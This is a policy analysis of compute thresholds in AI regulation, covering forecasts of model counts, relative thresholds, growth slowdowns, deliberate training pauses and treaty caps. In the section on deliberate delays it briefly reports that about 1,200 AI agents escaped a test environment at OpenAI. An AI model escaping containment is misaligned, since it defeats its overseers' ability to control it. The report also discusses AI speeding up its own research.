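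### Why the counts rise faster each year

Kumar and Manning's pattern has a simple consequence. Each tenfold band of model sizes gets about a tenth of the compute of the band above it, but its models are also about a tenth of the size. So each band contains roughly the same number of models. The number of new models above a threshold in a year is then approximately:

new models = models per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run

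In the forecast, developers release about 15 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest training run. The largest run grows 4.1x a year, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude, so each year about nine more new models should exceed any fixed threshold than the year before. The medians in the table fit this pattern, implying 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 over the next three years.

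The yearly additions rise by a similar amount, so the total grows by more each year, but not exponentially. It nearly doubles in 2025 and rises by only 41% in 2028. Epoch AI forecasts a stronger acceleration because the number of models near the largest run also grows, by 11% a year.

Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26, would delay the growth in the number of models above it by only about two years. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 would fall from 77 models to 24, but by the end of 2028 there would be 81. Grok 4's training compute would be five times the new threshold, the same ratio as between the largest model and the current threshold at the end of 2023.

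### Comparing the forecasts with recent counts

The latest detailed count, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, runs to about the middle of 2025 and includes 33 models, up from 24 at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 by the end of 2025, so the count had reached the bottom of their range with about half the year left. By July 2025, public estimates put three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), which is also the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year.

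These counts have wide margins of error. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it couldn't confidently place below 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 on its list, six have estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 or less, and eight have no numerical estimate. The list gives GPT-4.5 an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the model's benchmark scores. But Epoch AI's separate estimate of the chips and training time implies 0.9 to 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation, mostly above the American threshold.

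Developers have disclosed less since then, and there is no comparable public count for 2026. Bertuzzi wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold within months. That estimate is consistent with both forecasts but too vague to test either.

Kumar and Manning also ran their model on 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals included every observed count. This is weaker evidence for the forecast than they claim, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some intervals were wide. The interval for 2023 was 36 to 128 AI models above 10^23 FLOP, and the database had 54.

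Both forecasts become less reliable as a threshold falls further below the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to count as notable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. By 2028, the 10^25 FLOP threshold could be two or three orders of magnitude below the largest training run, so the true number of models above it could be several times the forecast.

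### From models to regulated developers

Regulators may supervise fewer than the 165 models forecast. The EU regulates only models that developers make available there, and some large Chinese models may never be offered there. One model on Epoch AI's list, Llama 4 Behemoth, was never released. A developer could also keep a model out of the EU to avoid the rules, or persuade the Commission that a model poses no systemic risk.

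Other differences would make the legal count higher. Epoch AI's forecast counts a base model and everything post-trained from it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once, though a regulator might count them separately. The forecasts also leave out companies that modify other developers' models, and the Commission counts the compute used to generate some synthetic data, which Epoch AI's estimates may miss.

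The 33 models on the list come from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. This matters most in the United States, where the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on the company as a whole. A developer that releases a fifth model above 10^26 must report on it but can use the same framework and auditors. Revenue tests further reduce the number of developers with the heaviest duties.

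In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. They argue that a compute threshold can quickly go out of date and may be hard for regulators to update. A system's risks also depend on the software around the model and the compute used to run it, neither of which counts towards training compute. Financial regulators already take a similar approach to companies whose products change quickly. Such a law would still need a test for which developers count as large.

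### Thresholds that move with the frontier

A relative threshold covers models trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning suggest, for example, that a regulator could identify the existing model with the most training compute every three months. Extra requirements would apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that compute.

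The median forecast is that a rule covering models within one order of magnitude of the largest would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That is about 60 models over the four years, compared with about 140 new models above 10^25 FLOP. A rule covering only models within half an order of magnitude would catch six to eight a year. These numbers stay steady because the threshold rises with the largest model, and the number of models in each size band below it hardly changes. The historical counts support this only loosely, since the number of models within one order of magnitude was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in the years from 2020 to 2023.

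A threshold set relative to the frontier would catch a steady number of models, making it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing. But a model could fall outside the rule just because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though it was as dangerous as before. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

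A relative rule would also require the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which developers rarely disclose. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if based on Grok 4, or 1.3 × 10^26 if the unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for the largest 2026 runs is right. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have duties only under the lower threshold, and couldn't tell which applied without knowing its competitors' figures. Developers would have to report their largest runs to the regulator, which would then publish the threshold before each period began.

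## How slower growth would change when thresholds apply

A compute threshold set above the size of today's training runs has no effect until a developer reaches it. The time that takes depends on how far away the threshold is and how fast the largest run grows:

years until crossing = log10(threshold ÷ largest run so far) ÷ growth in OOMs per year

A threshold of 10^28 FLOP is 20 times Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, a gap of 1.30 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If training compute grows 5x a year, or 0.70 OOMs, the largest run would reach the threshold in 1.9 years, around May 2027. At 2.5x a year, or 0.40 OOMs, it would take 3.3 years.

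The table does the same for other thresholds. The 2.5x rate is Epoch AI's reported growth in sales of AI computing power. The 1.4x rate is roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending on the largest training systems stopped rising.

| Growth of the largest run | Reaches 10^27 | Reaches 10^28 | Reaches 10^29 | Reaches 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year throughout | December 2025 | May 2027 | October 2028 | Spring 2030 |
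| 5x until the end of 2027, then 2.5x | December 2025 | May 2027 | Mid-2029 | End of 2031 |
| 5x until the end of 2027, then 1.4x | December 2025 | May 2027 | End of 2031 | 2038 |
| 2.5x a year throughout | April 2026 | October 2028 | Spring 2031 | Late 2033 |

Training compute takes 1.4 years to grow tenfold at 5x a year and 2.5 years at 2.5x a year, so the slower rate adds about 13 months for each remaining factor of ten. That delays the first 10^28 FLOP run by 17 months and the first 10^29 FLOP run by two and a half years. The delay also depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. If growth slows only after 2027, the largest run will already have reached about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the delay to 10^29 will be only seven or eight months.

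### How far the dates could be wrong

An error in the starting estimate moves every date by the same amount:

shift in years = log10(size of the error) ÷ growth in OOMs per year

Slower growth makes the dates less certain as well as later, because any error in the estimate of Grok 4's training compute shifts them further. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, every date is five months later at 5x a year, or nine months later at 2.5x. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 3 either way in estimates it labels "Confident". With that margin, the crossing of 10^28 could fall anywhere from September 2026 to January 2028 at 5x, or from August 2027 to the end of 2029 at 2.5x.

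An error in the growth rate shifts the projected date more for distant thresholds. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the trend is 4x to 6x a year, which gives a six-month range for when training compute reaches 10^28 FLOP and a ten-month range for 10^29 FLOP.

Forecasters also have to decide which run to start from. If the unofficial estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for 2026 models is right, and this is the largest run as of December 2026, growth of 5x a year from then would reach 10^28 FLOP in March 2028, ten months later than the trend from Grok 4 implies.

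### When smaller developers follow

A developer that grows as fast as the leader but has less compute crosses each threshold later:

lag in years = log10(leader's compute ÷ smaller developer's compute) ÷ growth in OOMs per year

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would cross a threshold 1.4 years after the leader if both grew at 5x a year, and 2.5 years after if both grew at 2.5x. For a threshold of 10^28 FLOP, the leader would cross in May 2027 and the smaller developer in October 2028 at the faster rate. At the slower rate, they would cross in October 2028 and spring 2031. Slower growth would give a regulator a longer period with only a few companies to supervise.

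The leading labs are much closer together than that. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had 2.7 times as much computing capacity as xAI at the end of 2025, a lag of seven or eight months if growth is 5x a year and 13 months if it is 2.5x. But xAI, which has the least capacity of the five, has the largest known training run. Among companies this close in size, the order in which they cross a threshold depends more on how each one divides its chips.

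The lag stays constant only if a slowdown affects every developer. A chip shortage might do so, but a rule in one country might slow only some of them. If the leader slowed to 2.5x a year and the smaller developer kept growing at 5x, the gap would halve every year, and a tenfold gap would close in 3.3 years.

A lag in compute is also different from a lag in capability. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They learn by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that others have tested, and reading published research. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have less to learn from and would probably slow somewhat too. On this argument, a smaller developer's capabilities depend partly on the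 leader's progress, even when its chip supply doesn't.

### Old thresholds, new thresholds and model counts

The largest training runs have already passed the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in existing laws, so a slowdown can't postpone the duties those laws place on the leading developers. But it would delay the effect of a threshold that a legislature sets now for future models. If legislators write a law for models above 10^28 because they expect the first one in mid-2027, slower growth might mean the law doesn't apply to any model until late 2028.

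The number of models above the old thresholds would keep rising in either case, because a run of fixed size gets cheaper. At Grok 4's estimated price, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $98 million in July 2025. If the computing speed a dollar buys in chips keeps rising 49% a year, the same run will cost about $24 million at the end of 2028. At the longer-run rate of about 30% a year, it will cost $39 million. Many more companies could afford either sum, though this year's rise in rental prices shows that the fall won't be steady.

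Kumar and Manning's finding that developers release about 15 models a year in each tenfold band of size gives a rough idea of the effect. If the largest run grows at 5x a year from Grok 4, it will be about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP at the end of 2028, compared with 1.2 × 10^28 at 2.5x. New models in that year would then be:

| Threshold, FLOP | New models in 2028, growth of 5x | New models in 2028, growth of 2.5x |
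|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 62 | 46 |
| 10^26 | 47 | 31 |
| 10^28 | 17 | 1 |

Slower growth removes about a quarter of the new models above 10^25 and nearly all of those above 10^28. Even if the largest run stopped growing, developers would keep releasing models above the lower thresholds every year, and the total would keep rising. A regulator of models above 10^25 therefore can't rely on a slowdown to limit its workload.

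### What slower compute growth does to capabilities

Thresholds are a proxy for capability, so it matters whether slower growth in compute also means slower growth in capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

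In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, the algorithms eventually improve at a steady rate too, in proportion to it. Both parts of the product then depend on growth in compute, which gives:

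growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research and training compute

Growth here is measured in orders of magnitude per year. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If compute growth fell from 5x to 2.5x a year, its rate would drop by 43%, so the time horizon's doubling time would lengthen from seven months to about twelve.

The constant stays the same only if, with the algorithms fixed, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each contain models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

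A single slope fitted both model families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. It explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after also correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. Ten times as much compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened a little for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two model families decisive evidence.

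The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, as reported in 2025. Projected spending stays close to the historical trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. At that pace, models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Completing them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they need comes after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays are longer still, and models would reach one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

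All of this assumes that compute for experiments, not the supply of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. Under that assumption, AI systems that did researchers' work would make little difference, so the model excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast applies only until such a process begins. If human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth in compute cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

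Time horizons have recently grown faster than this model allows. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about 10x a year, up from 3.3x on the old trend. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so under their equation research and training compute would also have had to grow about 10x a year. But OpenAI's total computing capacity grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and its spending on R&D compute rose only about 1.6x in 2025.

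Something other than compute has therefore sped up progress. Part of the speedup may be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, which developers expanded from a very small base. Another possible cause, which Whitfill and colleagues left out, is AI speeding up AI research. METR investigated this effect at Anthropic, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its conclusions. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x, and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check that part.

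OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. On ordinary research work, agents therefore seem to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a few hours, far below METR's 27. The agents did well at monitoring training runs (79%) and poorly at writing code for the systems that serve models (25%).

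The forecast of 2033 now looks too late, even with a slowdown. A month of work is about 170 hours, a little over two and a half doublings from 27 hours. AI would reach that length around September 2027 at METR's current pace, or in mid-2029 if the doubling time rises to twelve months. The comparison is rough because METR got the 27-hour figure on a new set of harder tasks with answers that are easy to check. Slower growth in compute could still delay longer tasks considerably, but the delay would start from a much later point than Whitfill and colleagues expected.

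### Deliberate delays

Developers can also choose to slow down. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January 2027 (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its CEO, Amodei, said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

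A postponement like this can delay the first crossing of a threshold by at most six weeks, and only if the delayed run would have been the first to cross it. At 5x a year, the largest run grows by about 20% in six weeks. A developer that keeps receiving chips during the delay could start a larger run in January and make up some of the difference.

The effect on capabilities may be smaller still. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has modelled several kinds of delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results for Anthropic's measures and for a rule that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The rule would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

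| Measure | Modelled delay (median) |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model is used to improve AI | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same milestones |

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a similar pattern for superintelligence, which a 14-day wait would delay by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently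 confirm the others. They point out that Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which is much longer than any of these measures would provide.

A limit on compute would do more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their compute for research that makes models more capable, including training them. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up, by about a year. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%. If the largest training run shrank in the same proportion, it would be 4.3 times smaller. That would set its growth back by 11 months if runs grow 5x a year, or 19 months if they grow 2.5x, and growth would then continue at its old rate. A developer could instead keep its largest run the same size by cutting experiments, and then the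 dates when runs reach compute thresholds would hardly change. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the cap, which acts at once, with waiting periods, which have more effect in the long run.

Outsiders can't verify a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic is the only source for the original date and the new one, and that it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models in November. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic told investors in October that it was holding back a pretraining run for more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Larsen and Dean want independent auditors to check how companies use their compute, which would also reveal the size of their training runs.

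According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a deal between competitors to slow down together could also count as an agreement to restrict output under US antitrust law, and the existing exemptions give only partial protection. OpenAI acted alone in the summer of 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model after about 1,200 of its AI agents escaped from a test environment. It has since released that model. A delay long enough to move a threshold by a year would probably need government backing.

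### Proposed caps on training

Some proposals would use compute thresholds to stop larger training runs altogether. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set these limits:

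| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Grok 4 used about 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At 30% utilisation, 16 H100s take 24 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and nearly seven years to perform 10^24, so a developer with unmonitored chips could not realistically reach the banned range.

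In an urgent case, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. Keeping the change beyond that would require approval from an executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

A fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. If they keep improving 3x a year, the cap of 10^24 would have to fall to 10^22 in about four years to hold capability constant, and eventually to the level of ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is much harder to define and monitor than the size of a training run.

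Other proposals set the cap at different levels. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier proposals with caps from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists caps from 10^24 to 10^27. The largest runs have passed nearly all of these levels and, if the unofficial estimates for 2026 are right, the highest one too. Slower growth would therefore do little to change when a cap starts to limit the largest runs, but it would reduce what developers give up by accepting one. If the largest run grows 5x a year from Grok 4, a cap of 10^27 would hold the largest run of December 2028 to less than a hundredth of its expected size. If growth is 2.5x a year, the same cap would hold that run to about an eleventh of its expected size.

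### Time for regulators to prepare

Suppose a government starts work now on rules for the largest models and needs two years to write them and hire people who can test the models. By December 2028, the largest run would be about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP if compute grows 5x a year, and 1.1 × 10^28 if it grows 2.5x. Slower growth would also make periodic reviews of a threshold easier to manage. Over two years, the interval between reviews in the FRONTIER Act, the largest run would grow 25-fold at 5x a year and about sixfold at 2.5x.

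Extra time helps only if governments use it. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a government can't slow AI research in a targeted way unless it has prepared. It would need reports from companies on how far they have automated their research, staff able to interpret them, and technology for verifying agreements with other countries. Fist and colleagues also want it to decide in advance what level of automated research is dangerous enough to act on. They are not sure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, and recommend these steps partly because most would be useful anyway.

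How much time a slowdown gives regulators in practice depends on algorithms. Multiplying growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency gives growth in effective compute, which follows capability more closely than FLOP does. The table shows how long a tenfold increase takes:

| Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Time for a tenfold increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
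| 5x a year | 3x a year | 10 months |
| 2.5x a year | 3x a year | 14 months |
| 2.5x a year | 1.9x a year, slowing in proportion to compute | 18 months |
| 2.5x a year | 9x a year, if AI fits two years of progress into one | 9 months |

If algorithms keep improving at their present rate, the slowdown gives a regulator about a third more time. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that algorithmic progress depends on compute, it gives about three-quarters more. But if AI systems doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow slightly faster than before the slowdown, even though the largest training runs would take much longer to reach each new threshold.
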